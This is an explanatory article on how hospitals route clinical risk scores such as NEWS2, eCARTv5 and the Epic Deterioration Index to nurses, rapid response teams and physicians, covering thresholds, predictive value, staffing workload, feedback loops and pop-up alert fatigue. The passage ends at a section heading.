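# Routing clinical risk scores through nurses and physicians instead of pop-up alerts

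## How a risk score becomes a bedside decision

A clinical risk score is a model's estimate, based on the patient record, of how likely a patient is to have a particular event within a set time, such as a transfer to intensive care in the next 24 hours. Hospitals use these scores mostly on general wards, where one nurse looks after several patients and measures their vital signs only every few hours. A score has no effect until somebody acts on it, so hospitals set rules for who hears about a high score and what that person must do. The score and its rules together make up an early warning system. Some hospitals put a message on the physician's screen, some have a nurse in another building read the chart first, and others send a critical care nurse to the bedside.

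### One patient, seven steps

In an invented but ordinary case, a 68-year-old woman is two days out from bowel surgery. At ten in the evening, her nurse records 18 breaths a minute, an oxygen saturation of 95% without extra oxygen, a systolic blood pressure of 132, a pulse of 88 and a temperature of 37.4 °C. At two in the morning, her saturation is the same, but she is taking 22 breaths a minute, her systolic pressure is 108, her pulse is 104 and her temperature is 38.3 °C. She is awake and talks sensibly. No single reading would alarm an experienced nurse, but her score on NEWS2, the British National Early Warning Score, has risen from 1 to 6.

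Seven things now have to happen in order. Someone enters the readings, the score is calculated, it crosses the alert threshold, the system or a colleague notifies someone, that person assesses the patient, a clinician decides on treatment, and the treatment works or fails.

The process can fail at the first step. If the nurse is busy with another patient and misses the two o'clock round, the record still holds the ten o'clock readings and the score stays at 1. *Effect of a Wireless Vital Sign Monitoring System* links missed deterioration to these intermittent checks and to nursing workload. *Performance of the Afferent Limb of Rapid Response Systems* (Difonzo, 2019), a review of 31 studies, also found unrecorded vital signs to be a factor. *Barriers and facilitating factors related to use of early warning score* describes one hospital's review of 144 serious adverse events, which found that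 staff had monitored the patient late in 81% of cases and had followed the whole escalation protocol in only 12.

Complete data do not guarantee an alert. A nurse can miscalculate the score, a laboratory result can still be pending, or the illness may barely affect the measurements the score uses. *Successfully initiating an escalation of care in acute ward settings* cites evidence that some patients reach intensive care without ever triggering an alert. In such cases, a low score can itself do harm by falsely reassuring staff.

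Someone then has to call for help. "Afferent limb failure" means that a patient met the criteria for a call, but staff made it late or not at all. *Diurnal variation in the performance of rapid response systems* locates these failures in detecting the abnormal signs, recording them and acting on them. Published estimates of how often staff fail to escalate run from 10% to 50%, a range wide enough to suggest that the studies did not all measure the same thing. *A model-based cost-utility analysis of an automated notification system for deteriorating patients* attributes the problem to reliance on individual bedside staff and presents automatic notification of someone else as a backup. The backup still depends on the person notified, who may be busy with another emergency or worn down by earlier false alarms (alert fatigue).

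Clinicians carry out the last three steps. The clinician who responds may decide the patient can wait, or may recognize the danger but lack the authority to treat it. Treatment may also come too late or not work. Toma, Bedreag and colleagues (2026) argue in *Implementation of a Rapid Response System in a University Hospital* that hospitals have historically had enough warning signs but too few reliable ways to act on them in time.

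### Deterioration, sepsis and the clock

Clinical deterioration is a ward patient's decline toward intensive care, cardiac arrest or death. To measure it, Edelson, Churpek and colleagues (2024), in *Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence*, counted deaths on the ward and direct transfers from the ward to intensive care within 24 hours of a score. By this kind of measure, 4.6% of 362,926 hospital stays in one US health system included a deterioration. The definition is awkward because staff decide on transfers, so an alert that prompts an earlier transfer helps cause the event it predicted.

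One common cause is sepsis, life-threatening organ dysfunction that arises when the body's response to an infection goes wrong. *Clinical Outcomes for Emergency Department Presentations of Sepsis* gives a death rate of 15% to 50%. Under the current international recommendations, the *Surviving Sepsis Campaign Adult Guidelines* (2026), hosted by the Society of Critical Care Medicine (SCCM), patients with possible, probable or definite septic shock, and those with probable or definite sepsis without shock, should get antibiotics immediately, ideally within one hour of recognition. If sepsis is only possible and there is no shock, clinicians should investigate quickly and, if the concern persists, give antibiotics within three hours of first suspecting it. Patients who need intensive care should get there within six hours.

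The evidence behind these deadlines is weaker than their precision suggests. The guideline panel rates its certainty as very low for all the antibiotic timings and low for the six-hour admission deadline. Some observational studies have found that mortality rises 7–9% for each hour antibiotics are delayed, but differences between patients may explain part of that rise, because physicians tend to treat obvious cases first and those patients differ from the rest in other ways too. Delay probably matters, most of all in shock, but it is much less clear how much an hour's delay would raise the risk for the woman on the surgical ward.

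The guideline's time limits start when a person recognizes or suspects sepsis, so an unread alert doesn't start them. An alert also can't settle the diagnosis, because sepsis is diagnosed clinically and the guideline warns against ruling it in or out on a single test. Someone has to examine the patient, since her fever and fast pulse could come from a leak where the surgeon joined the bowel, from pneumonia or from a clot in the lung.

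### Who may act without a physician's order

The bedside nurse can repeat the measurements, watch the patient more closely and call for help. The charge nurse, who runs the ward for that shift, can free a colleague to help and press for a response when a physician does not call back. Orlando Health's *Rapid Response Team* (2007), a hospital policy last revised in 2023, lets any staff member, the patient or the family call the team, and worry about the patient is reason enough. The bedside nurse or charge nurse then stays to help.

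A rapid response nurse has critical care skills and comes from outside the ward. Under the Orlando policy, this nurse leads the team, assesses the patient, makes sure someone has called the attending physician, reports findings and recommendations, and arranges a transfer if needed. The nurse may also start treatment from protocol orders where the hospital has them.

Those protocols set the legal limits of the job. Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), US hospital staff give drugs on the order of a responsible practitioner or under standing orders, which are instructions that a hospital approves in advance for a defined situation. *Medicare and Medicaid Programs Reform of Hospital and Critical Access Hospital Conditions* (2012), a rule in the Federal Register, requires medical staff, nursing and pharmacy to approve standing orders. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS),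 the agency that runs Medicare, told state inspectors in the letter *Standing Orders in Hospitals* (2008) that paperwork should not delay an emergency response, so a team can act before the physician signs the order. CMS also warned in the letter that patients could be harmed if hospitals routinely expect nurses to make clinical decisions outside their scope of practice.

Lakeridge Health's *Critical Care Response Team (CCRT) Adult In-Patient* (2024), a directive from an Ontario hospital group, lists what certified team members may start on their own. Our patient's blood pressure has dropped by more than 20 points, so she qualifies under its heading for low blood pressure and shock. A team member could give her oxygen, record an electrocardiogram, send urgent blood tests, take blood cultures because her temperature is above 38 °C, and order a chest x-ray. If her lungs sounded clear, the same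 person could give half a litre of fluid and repeat it once. The list doesn't include antibiotics, so the treatment with the one-hour target has to wait for a prescriber even if the nurse arrives quickly. The team must also inform the responsible practitioner and its own intensivist.

Intensivists are physicians who specialize in intensive care, and hospitalists are physicians who mainly provide general care to hospital inpatients. Both may write orders, as may residents, who are physicians still in training. Whether one of them comes with the team depends on the country and the hospital. Toma and colleagues report that nurses or respiratory therapists lead most teams in the United States, nurses lead most teams in Britain, and physicians usually lead them in Australia, New Zealand and Scandinavia. The same alert can therefore bring someone who can prescribe at the bedside or someone who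 has to phone a prescriber.

### Scores added by hand and scores learned from data

A nurse can work out a NEWS2 score with only a chart and a pen. The Royal College of Physicians' *National Early Warning Score (NEWS) 2* (2017) assigns 0 to 3 points to each of six measurements, depending on how far it is from normal: breathing rate, oxygen saturation, systolic blood pressure, pulse, consciousness and temperature. A patient on extra oxygen gets 2 more points. Our patient's score of 6 at two o'clock is made up of 2 points for breathing rate and 1 each for oxygen saturation, blood pressure, pulse and temperature.

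The score indicates who should assess the patient and how urgently. A total of 1 to 4 requires assessment by a registered nurse. A score of 3 on any single measurement requires urgent review, usually by a ward doctor. A total of 5 or 6 requires urgent review by a ward doctor or an acute team nurse. At 7 or more, a team with critical care skills makes an emergency assessment. Clinical concern always overrides a low total.

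A machine-learning score replaces the fixed points with a formula that software derives from past patients' data. *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* describes a recent US model trained on 901,491 admissions to predict intensive care transfer or death within 24 hours. The model combines vital signs, laboratory values, demographics and nursing documentation through gradient-boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It can pick up combinations that no points table contains, and its score can update whenever a new result arrives. However, nurses cannot check its arithmetic, and a hospital that buys such a model still has to decide who responds at which score.

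A simpler risk score can be more accurate than a complex one. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores using a measure that runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1.0 for perfect separation of patients who deteriorate from those who do not. eCARTv5 reached 0.895, the original NEWS 0.829, and the Epic Deterioration Index, a widely available proprietary model, 0.808. The paper's affiliations include AgileMD, the company that sells eCART. The scores differed more sharply in lead time, the interval between alert and event. At matched high-risk thresholds, the median was 11 hours for eCARTv5, 8 hours for NEWS and 1 hour for the Epic index, which leaves little time for a route with several handovers.

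### Six routes and the person in each

A route is the path from score to action: who receives the score, by what channel, and with what duty to respond. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, reviewed nine deployed systems whose recipients ranged from remote nurses to emergency staff reading a shared screen, and one system messaged a pharmacist at the same time as it flagged the patient to the physician. Most hospital designs are a version or a mixture of these six:

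| Route | Who receives the score | What that person must do |
|---|---|---|
| Pop-up alert | Whoever has the patient's record open, often a physician | Acknowledge the message, with freedom to dismiss it |
| Remote nurse | A nurse off site who watches many wards | Assess the patient from the record and decide whether to contact staff on site |
| Rapid response or rounding nurse | A critical care nurse in the hospital, by phone or worklist | Assess the patient, usually in person, and involve a physician if needed |
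| Bedside nurse | The nurse caring for the patient | Acknowledge the alert; in stricter versions, assess the patient and notify a physician |
| Physician confirmation | The treating physician | Decide whether the predicted problem is present and record the answer |
| Specialist team | Clinicians from outside the treating team | Assess the patient and advise; the treating physician decides |

Vendors and hospitals describe nearly all of these as having a "human in the loop", meaning that a person stands between the model's output and the patient. The phrase obscures large differences in what that person must do. With a passive display, such as a colored number in the ward's patient list, staff may ignore the score. A duty to acknowledge the score ensures a click and perhaps a moment's attention. A duty to assess requires a nurse to spend time on every flagged patient, including the many who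 turn out to be stable. A duty to decide falls to someone with authority to treat, who may still rely on the computer when their own judgment would have been better (automation bias).

### How researchers test a route

A randomized trial assigns alerts to patients or whole wards at random, so any other differences between the groups should be due to chance. Randomizing whole wards has a practical advantage because a nurse who has learned from one patient's alerts may also treat the next patient differently.

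A stepped-wedge trial eventually gives the system to every ward or hospital, in random order. Researchers compare the sites that have started with those still waiting and adjust for changes over time. A staggered rollout in which managers choose the order looks similar but is weaker because, as Taj and colleagues point out, hospitals with better informatics or more response staff may go first.

In a before-and-after study, Toma and colleagues compared surgical patients from 2023 with those from 2024, the year their hospital introduced a mobile intensive care team. This comparison can't separate the team's effect from the effects of anything else that changed between the two years.

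Regression discontinuity compares patients who score just below the alert threshold with those who score just above it. The two groups have almost the same risk, but only the higher-scoring group triggers alerts, so a sudden change in outcomes at the threshold is good evidence that the alert caused it. This evidence applies only to patients near the threshold, not to the sickest patients on the ward, who score well above it.

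## Setting an alert threshold that staff can handle

The woman on the surgical ward reached 6 points at two in the morning. Whether staff are alerted depends on her hospital's threshold. Edelson and colleagues compared six scores in the Yale New Haven system and reported results for two common thresholds on the original NEWS, on which she would also score 6. An alert at 5 points would have flagged 32% of hospital stays and caught 84% of the deteriorations. An alert at 7 would have flagged 14% and caught 67%, and her score would not have triggered it. The lower threshold finds more sick patients but more than doubles the number that staff have to assess.

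### Why most alerts are false

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event whom the system flagged beforehand. Positive predictive value is the share of alerts followed by the event. Dividing 1 by the positive predictive value gives the reviews per true case, the number of flagged patients a nurse must assess to find one who will deteriorate.

The C statistic, an accuracy measure that runs from 0.5 to 1.0, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorates has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. It does not depend on the alert threshold or on how common deterioration is, so a hospital cannot use it alone to work out how many alerts its nurses will get or how many will be false.

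For that, the hospital needs Bayes' rule:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × event rate) ÷ [(sensitivity × event rate) + (false alarm rate × (1 − event rate))]

The false alarm rate is the share of patients without the event whom the system flags. For example, a score might flag 49% of the patients who will deteriorate and 6.8% of those who will not. If 100 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, it produces 49 true alerts and 61 false ones, a positive predictive value of 44%. If 29 deteriorate, it produces 14 true alerts and 66 false ones, or about 18%. If only 10 do, it produces 5 true alerts and 67 false ones, or 7%. The score flags the same percentage of each group in all three cases, but when deterioration is rare, a small error rate among hundreds of stable patients produces far more alerts than the few patients who are getting worse.

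### Kaiser's threshold in numbers

The middle case resembles Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a 21-hospital system where remote nurses screen the alerts. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, 2020) describes a model that recalculates each patient's risk every hour and issues an alert when the risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward within 12 hours reaches 8%. The model has a C statistic of 0.82. At the 8% threshold, its sensitivity is 49% and it produces one new alert a day for every 35 patients. Kaiser therefore accepted a system that misses about half the deteriorations. Even so, if the model's probabilities are right, a patient exactly at the threshold has a 92% chance of avoiding both outcomes over the next 12 hours.

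The daily number of alerts follows from the number of patients. Kaiser's study hospitals had about 153,000 eligible stays a year, each lasting about 3.5 days, so they held about 1,470 of these patients on an average day. One alert a day for every 35 patients makes 42 alerts a day, or about 15,300 a year. Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020), in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*, report about 16,000. The figures are close, considering that the stays come from 19 hospitals and the reported alerts from all 21.

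Estimating the positive predictive value takes more guesswork. In the records from 2010 to 2013 that Kaiser used to build the model, patients deteriorated in 19,153 of 649,418 stays, or 2.9%. At a sensitivity of 49%, the model would catch about 14 of those per 1,000 stays. Between 2015 and 2019, patients reached the alert threshold in 43,949 of 548,838 stays, or 80 per 1,000. If 14 of those 80 were true cases, the positive predictive value would be about 18%, or five to six reviews per true case. This calculation mixes two cohorts and assumes that the 49% applies to whole hospital stays. If patients deteriorated in 4% of the later stays instead of 2.9%, the estimate would be nearer 25%.

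### From alerts to nurses on shift

The 21 hospitals get 16,000 alerts a year, or about two a day each. That is not much work for one nurse, but *Advance Alert Monitor Program* (2023), a profile from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), reports 4.2 full-time rapid response nurses per hospital. Keeping one nurse on duty for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before any allowance for holidays or sick leave. A hospital that wants a response at any hour therefore has to pay for roughly this many nurses whether it gets two alerts a day or six. Kaiser's nurses have no regular patients of their own and also make rounds of other high-risk patients.

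The remote nurses are easier to share among hospitals. They handle about 44 alerts a day for the whole region, or one every 33 minutes on average. Escobar acknowledges that Kaiser spreads the program's cost over 21 hospitals and that many others may not be able to do the same.

An average also doesn't show how many alerts come on the busiest days. If alerts arrived independently, a hospital averaging two a day would still get five or more on about one day in 16. Kaiser's rapid response nurses have three hours to assess the patient, consult the hospitalist and document what they did, so several alerts on one night could put them behind.

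Duke University Hospital sends more alerts to fewer people. DIHI, Duke's health innovation institute, reported in April 2026 that its model pages the charge nurse of the hospital's Patient Response Team 8.7 times a day. The pages concern only intermediate and stepdown units, which care for patients too sick for an ordinary ward but not sick enough for intensive care. Assuming each page takes half an hour to handle, they would take more than four hours of nursing time a day. The institute also counts 3,966 pages since the launch in May 2025, which works out at about 12 a day. The institute does not explain the difference, though the team has changed the system since launch in ways that would reduce the number.

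One of those changes was to the silencing window, the period after an alert during which the system sends no further alerts about the same patient. Duke's model recalculates every 20 minutes, so without silencing, a patient who stayed above the threshold all day could set off 72 pages. A four-hour window caps that at six, and the current six-hour window caps it at four. But if a patient is stable when the nurse visits and worsens an hour later, the system sends no new page for most of the shift. Long windows are safest where the first alert also puts the patient on somebody's list for repeat visits.

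The 3,966 pages were about 1,437 hospital stays, or nearly three pages per stay. If each page required a new assessment, counting patients instead of pages would understate the workload by almost two thirds. Rounding nurses at Duke Raleigh, which gets 2.3 pages a day, are tracking how many pages lead to a written note, to find out whether repeat pages are worth answering.

Duke Regional's project team planned to choose cutoffs for medium, high and critical risk before going live, based partly on how many patients the hospital's nurses could see. Between January and March 2026, the system logged 119 notifications in five departments. The team was comparing these with nurse consultations, rapid response calls, transfers and deaths.

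### When staff can review only so many patients

Net benefit is a way of weighing true alerts against false ones. *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* applies the usual formula, so *Machine Learning Models for Sepsis* can serve as the reference for it:

Net benefit = (true positives ÷ N) − (false positives ÷ N) × p ÷ (1 − p)

Here N is the number of patients and p is the lowest risk at which staff consider a review worthwhile. If p is 8%, the last fraction is 0.087, which means the hospital would accept about 11 needless reviews to find one true case. With the 14 true and 66 false alerts per 1,000 stays estimated above, net benefit is 0.014 minus 0.0057, or about 0.008. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (2025) explains that a gain of 0.01 is equivalent to finding one more true case per 100 people with no extra false alarms. The alerts in this example are therefore equivalent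 to finding about eight deteriorations per 1,000 stays with no needless reviews. This is only an illustration, because Kaiser's 8% is the risk over the next 12 hours, while the alert counts cover whole stays.

The formula assumes that somebody reviews every flagged patient. Suppose the nurses have time to review only 40 of the 80. If they take alerts in the order they arrive, they will find about 7 of the 14 true cases and get half the benefit. If they raise the threshold and review the 40 patients with the highest scores, they might find 10. Net benefit would then be 0.0074, nearly 90% of the original with half as many reviews.

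In *Assessing the net benefit of machine learning models*, Singh, Shah and Vickers (2023) use the term "realized net benefit" for the benefit that remains after accounting for such capacity limits. In one example, a hospital has three free intensive care beds, so correctly identifying a fourth patient who needs one achieves nothing. If the hospital can convert surgical beds for patients at very high risk, it recovers some of the lost benefit, but each false positive then does more harm because it takes a bed from a surgical patient. Hospitals can calculate realized net benefit before bedside staff see any scores.

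In *A framework for making predictive models useful in practice*, Jung, Kashyap and colleagues (2020) simulated how staff capacity affected the benefit of a model at Stanford. The model predicted death within a year and prompted physicians to discuss the patient's wishes for future care. The general medicine service admitted about nine patients a day. With time for one conversation a day, the team achieved just under half of the best-case benefit, and with time for five it achieved nearly all of it, because few days had four or more suitable patients. If a conversation took two days to complete on average, some patients went home first and the benefit fell to about 75%.

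Stanford could reach many of the missed patients by offering the conversation after discharge. In the simulation, an outpatient service that succeeded half the time did more good than adding capacity for one more inpatient conversation a day. Staff can't make up a missed response to a deteriorating patient later, so overloading a rapid response nurse probably loses a larger share of the benefit than in the simulation.

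A hospital can also start from the number of reviews its staff can handle and calculate the sensitivity at that limit. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* does this for a model that predicts death within 30 days among intensive care patients. To identify 90% of the deaths, the model had to flag 37 of every 100 patients. With alerts limited to 10 in 100, it identified 52%, and staff would have reviewed about two patients for each death identified. In a second database from other hospitals, the model identified only 34% of deaths at the same limit, with about three reviews for each. A hospital therefore needs to test the limit on its own patients before telling its nurses how many reviews to expect for each death identified.

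### Accuracy, lead time and benefit

The choice of score affects the workload at any threshold. The Epic Deterioration Index comes from Epic Systems, whose patient record software covered 48% of US acute care beds in 2022. According to *Predicting Intensive Care Transfers and Other Unforeseen Events*, the index recalculates every 15 minutes, and Epic has not published its structure or how it trained the model.

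To compare the index fairly with NEWS and eCARTv5, Edelson and colleagues matched the lower thresholds to the sensitivity of a NEWS score of 5, and the higher ones to the specificity of a NEWS score of 7, meaning the share of patients without the event who trigger no alert. They did the matching on single readings, so the results per hospital stay still differ:

| Score and threshold | Stays flagged | Deteriorations caught | Patients flagged per deterioration caught | Median lead time |
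|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEWS, 5 | 31.8% | 84.2% | 8.2 | 31 hours |
| eCARTv5, 94 | 20.3% | 83.8% | 5.3 | 22 hours |
| Epic index, 41 | 33.5% | 82.0% | 8.9 | 31 hours |
| NEWS, 7 | 14.2% | 67.3% | 4.6 | 8 hours |
| eCARTv5, 97 | 12.9% | 76.1% | 3.7 | 11 hours |
| Epic index, 54 | 10.5% | 53.7% | 4.2 | 1 hour |

At the lower threshold, eCARTv5 would have detected almost as many deteriorations as NEWS while flagging 41,540 fewer stays over nearly five years. That is three or four fewer patients to assess each day at each of the seven hospital campuses.

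The Epic index's median lead time of one hour at its higher threshold reflects missed patients more than late alerts. The researchers entered zero hours for every deterioration that a score missed, and at this threshold the index missed 46% of them, so nearly half the values behind the median are zeros. At the lower threshold, where the index caught 82% of deteriorations, its median lead time was the same as that of NEWS.

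Other studies have ranked the scores differently. Edelson and colleagues cite three evaluations from other universities, and in two of them the Epic index appeared to do better than NEWS. One of those two counted rapid response calls as deteriorations, which may have made the index look more accurate than it was if staff made some of the calls because they had seen a high Epic score.

The newer *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5* (2025), which also lists AgileMD as an affiliation, compared eCARTv5 with NEWS in 1.8 million past stays at 21 hospitals. The C statistic was 0.834 for eCARTv5 and 0.766 for NEWS. At the high-risk thresholds, 14% of eCARTv5 readings and 10% of NEWS readings preceded a deterioration, with a median lead time of 5 hours for eCARTv5 and 3 hours for NEWS. When eCARTv5 ran live in a further 205,946 admissions, its C statistic was 0.828.

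NEWS had scored 0.829 in the Yale data with the same formula. The two studies had different patients and used different methods. Edelson and colleagues drew one random reading per stay, whereas the later study used every reading, which tends to lower the C statistic. C statistics from separate studies are therefore a poor basis for choosing between products. Local record keeping also affects the results. In the largest of the three health systems, where nurses seem to have recorded breathing rates less often, eCARTv5 scored 0.807 on past stays, slightly below the 0.812 of its older and simpler version.

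More accurate models have not reliably improved outcomes. Kaiser's model, which had a C statistic of 0.82, was part of a program associated with lower mortality. NEWS had the second-highest positive predictive value in the Yale comparison, but DIHI reports that when Duke built it into the patient record as an automatic warning, it did not reduce unexpected transfers or deaths, and its alarms exhausted the ward nurses. An older review, *Clinical Implementation of Predictive Models Embedded within Electronic Health Record Systems*, found 44 studies of models in use. Outcomes improved in 22 studies and did not improve in 10. The other 12 did not measure outcomes, often reporting the model's accuracy instead.

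The eCARTv5 paper warns that accuracy may not help patients, because the event has to be preventable and the prediction has to prompt a lifesaving action. A more accurate score spares nurses some visits to stable patients, which helps a lot on a busy night, but it cannot free an intensive care bed or give nurses the authority to prescribe. Measuring the effect of accuracy alone would take a trial that changes only the score and keeps its route through nurses and physicians the same.

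### Why a successful model looks worse after launch

In the earlier example of 1,000 stays, 29 patients deteriorate and 80 trigger alerts, 14 of them correctly. If nurses respond to the alerts and prevent 5 of those 14 deteriorations, the model's measured performance falls even though the model hasn't changed. Only 9 of the 80 alerts now precede an event, so the positive predictive value drops from 18% to 11%. Sensitivity falls from 49% to 38%, because the model flags only 9 of the 24 patients who still deteriorate.

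*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can look less accurate when clinicians act on its predictions and prevent the outcome. In one example, a model predicts low blood pressure in ward patients with sepsis. Clinicians give fluids and hydrocortisone, blood pressure stays stable, and the prediction counts as an error. Staff may then lose trust in a model that is helping their patients. Alerts can also make a model look better than it is by prompting transfers to intensive care.

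Good accuracy after launch does not prove that a model helps patients either. van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, proved this for a simplified setting with one yes-or-no patient characteristic and one treatment that either everyone or no one had received before. In that setting, if a hospital starts treating only the high-risk group, a fall in the C statistic means that the treatment is helping them, and a rise means that it is harming them. A hospital could not use this rule as a test, because real wards are more complicated and most patients there already get some treatment. But the result shows why accuracy alone is a bad reason to keep or drop a model.

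Models also get worse for reasons such as new kinds of patients and new treatments. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* simulated five years of use on past records. Without retraining, the C statistic fell from 0.852 in 2019 to 0.799 in 2024. Staff preventing the predicted outcomes cannot explain this decline, because nobody acted on the simulated predictions. With weekly retraining, the C statistic fell only to 0.838, and retraining every two weeks or every month did about as well. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* found little drift between 2016 and 2019 in a model used across the US Veterans Health Administration, but still recommends regular audits.

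When a model's positive predictive value falls, the hospital has to find out whether the model has become less accurate or nurses are preventing the events it predicts. Running the model silently before launch, as Duke did throughout 2024, gives a baseline that no alert has influenced. After launch, software can match each prediction with what later happened to the patient. *DEPLOYR* (2023) describes a Stanford system that does this and can track net benefit as well as accuracy. Balcarcel and colleagues also suggest measuring how often clinicians follow the alerts. If they nearly always do, a decline in apparent accuracy is more likely to reflect prevention. A randomized trial in which some wards or hospitals work without the model gives the strongest evidence.

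Retraining can make the problem worse. The new data include high-risk patients whom nurses rescued, so an algorithm that learns from those records will treat such patients as low-risk and may stop flagging them. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) explains that the retrained model estimates risk with the old model in use, but clinicians take the score to mean the risk without the old model. It examines the remedy of a hold-out set, a group of patients whose clinicians do not see the score, so that their records show what happens under ordinary care. Those patients go without any benefit the alerts bring, so a hold-out set becomes harder to justify as the system improves.

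*Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) compared a fixed and a continually retrained version of a model for nausea after surgery. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the monitoring procedure raised an alarm about the fixed version, while the retrained version adapted and kept its probabilities accurate. Even with accurate probabilities, nurses get more alerts if more patients cross the same 8% threshold after an update or a bad flu season. *From model failure to system harm* warns that hospitals that monitor only accuracy can miss such changes, and that screening alerts before they reach physicians may just move the work to someone else. Each retraining is therefore a reason to recount the alerts and check that the nurses on shift can still answer them.

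## Pop-up alerts in the patient record

A hospital can add a pop-up alert to its record software without hiring anyone. The alert reaches staff who already have the patient's record open. Once programmers have built it, sending another thousand alerts costs almost nothing, but reading them takes up staff members' attention. Results from randomized trials of pop-ups have ranged from lower mortality to a possible rise in deaths.

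### From trigger to dismissal

*Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) tested a pop-up at six hospitals in the Yale New Haven system that warned of an abrupt fall in the kidneys' ability to filter blood. The condition causes no symptoms, and staff record it in fewer than half of the hospital patients who have it, so a reminder seemed an obvious remedy.

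A fixed rule about creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys clear, triggered the alert. A patient qualified if creatinine had risen by 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours, or to 1.5 times its lowest value in the previous week. The software checked the rule whenever somebody opened the patient's chart. This kind of pop-up can't reach anyone while the chart is closed, but the wait is often short. The trial automatically enrolled patients when their chart was next open, a median of half an hour after the kidney injury.

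Only clinicians who could enter orders saw the alert: physicians at every level, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. It had a button that added kidney injury to the patient's problem list, and a link to an order set, a prepared menu of blood tests, urine tests and kidney imaging. The researchers left out intravenous fluids because they wanted only orders with minimal risk. Clinicians who responded that they agreed or disagreed that the patient had kidney injury did not see the alert again for 48 hours. Those who closed it without answering saw it again the next time they opened the record. The 48 hours were counted separately for each clinician, and a typical patient had seven clinicians.

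In SCREEN, a large sepsis trial in Saudi Arabia, the alert appeared when a physician opened the patient's file. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients* (Arabi, Alsaawi and colleagues, 2021) lists four possible replies. "Yes", meaning that the patient's condition fits sepsis, silenced the alert for 24 hours, and "no" silenced it for 12. "Remind me later" and "I am not from the primary team" left it active, so it came back each time a physician opened the file. The last reply is an override reason, an explanation for not acting. It also addresses a weakness of chart-based alerts, which can appear to a visiting specialist who is not responsible for the problem.

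A hospital can also delay the alert until the clinician starts entering orders. *Interruptive Versus Noninterruptive Clinical Decision Support* (Blecker, Pandya and colleagues, 2019) describes a heart failure reminder, one version of which worked this way. A clinician entering orders is already deciding on treatment, whereas someone opening a chart may only want to check a potassium result. For a deteriorating patient, though, waiting for the next order could use up the time gained by an early warning.

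### What interruption adds

The other version of the heart failure reminder was a passive display, a line in the sidebar that clinicians could read or ignore. Clinicians tend to prefer passive displays, though they admit they may not notice them. A trial at Vanderbilt University Medical Center measured how much difference this makes.

*Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025) compared two alert designs in neurology clinics that did not routinely ask patients about suicide. When a patient checked in, a model estimated the risk of a suicide attempt within 30 days. The estimate was 2% or higher in 596 of 7,732 visits, and for each of these the software randomly chose one of the designs. In 289 visits, the clinician got a pop-up as well as an icon. In the other 307, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in the summary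 panel beside the chart, and hovering over them showed the same message as the pop-up.

Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with the passive display. Both showed the same information, so the interruption caused the difference. The passive display may have had no effect, since clinicians in the same clinics had documented an assessment in 8% of visits with similar patients a year earlier, when there was no display.

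After a pop-up, clinicians clicked that they would assess the patient in 121 visits (42% of all visits), but they documented an assessment in only 63 of these (22% of all visits). Some may have asked the questions without recording the answers, and others may have clicked to clear the screen.

The trial can't show whether the pop-up prevented harm, because neither group had a recorded suicide attempt, episode of suicidal thoughts or psychiatric admission in the next 30 days. The average predicted risk was above 3%, which should have meant about 20 attempts. Either the model greatly overestimated the risk in these clinics or Vanderbilt's records missed events that other hospitals treated. If the model overestimated the risk, most of the extra conversations were with patients in little danger.

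### Alert fatigue

Each pop-up takes a clinician's attention from something else, and alert fatigue sets in as the interruptions add up. In the kidney injury trial, the software generated 226,316 alerts for 6,030 patients, or about 38 per patient, including the silent alerts it logged for the control group. The same clinicians were also getting pop-ups about many other subjects, including sepsis and drug interactions.

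*Lessons Learned from Sepsis Microlearning Intervention* (2025), by researchers at the University of Minnesota, reports an extreme case from a stepped-wedge trial at a large academic health system. Compliance with sepsis best practices had stayed low there through several improvement projects, so the team attached short lessons to an alert in the record. The alert fired more than 30,000 times, and nurses opened the lessons 30 times. Antibiotic delays did not change measurably. Nurses in the middle of a task have little reason to stop for a lesson, and the team blamed the method of delivery. It still believed the lessons covered real gaps in knowledge.

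Even in trials where staff responded to some alerts, they ignored a large share of them. At Vanderbilt, 58% of visits with a pop-up ended without a decision to assess the patient. In SCREEN, where managers tracked replies, physicians never acknowledged an alert for 28% of patients who triggered one, and nurses never did for 27%.

These figures do not measure fatigue directly, because many dismissals are correct. If 18% of alerts precede a deterioration, as estimated for Kaiser's model, a clinician who acted on every true alert and dismissed every false one would still override 82% of them. To detect fatigue, a hospital would have to check whether staff dismiss a larger share of true alerts as the total number of alerts grows. A low override rate can also be a bad sign, if staff accept alerts only because that is the fastest way to close the window.

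Hospitals may keep poor alerts running because administrators and clinicians judge them by different standards. In interviews for *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators considered an alert successful if it functioned as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations or respond to a safety event. Clinicians wanted alerts to change treatment, improve outcomes and be widely accepted. An alert that everybody dismisses can therefore still meet the administrators' standard. The study suggests that how much an alert interrupts should depend on how critical the problem is.

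### Two disappointing results

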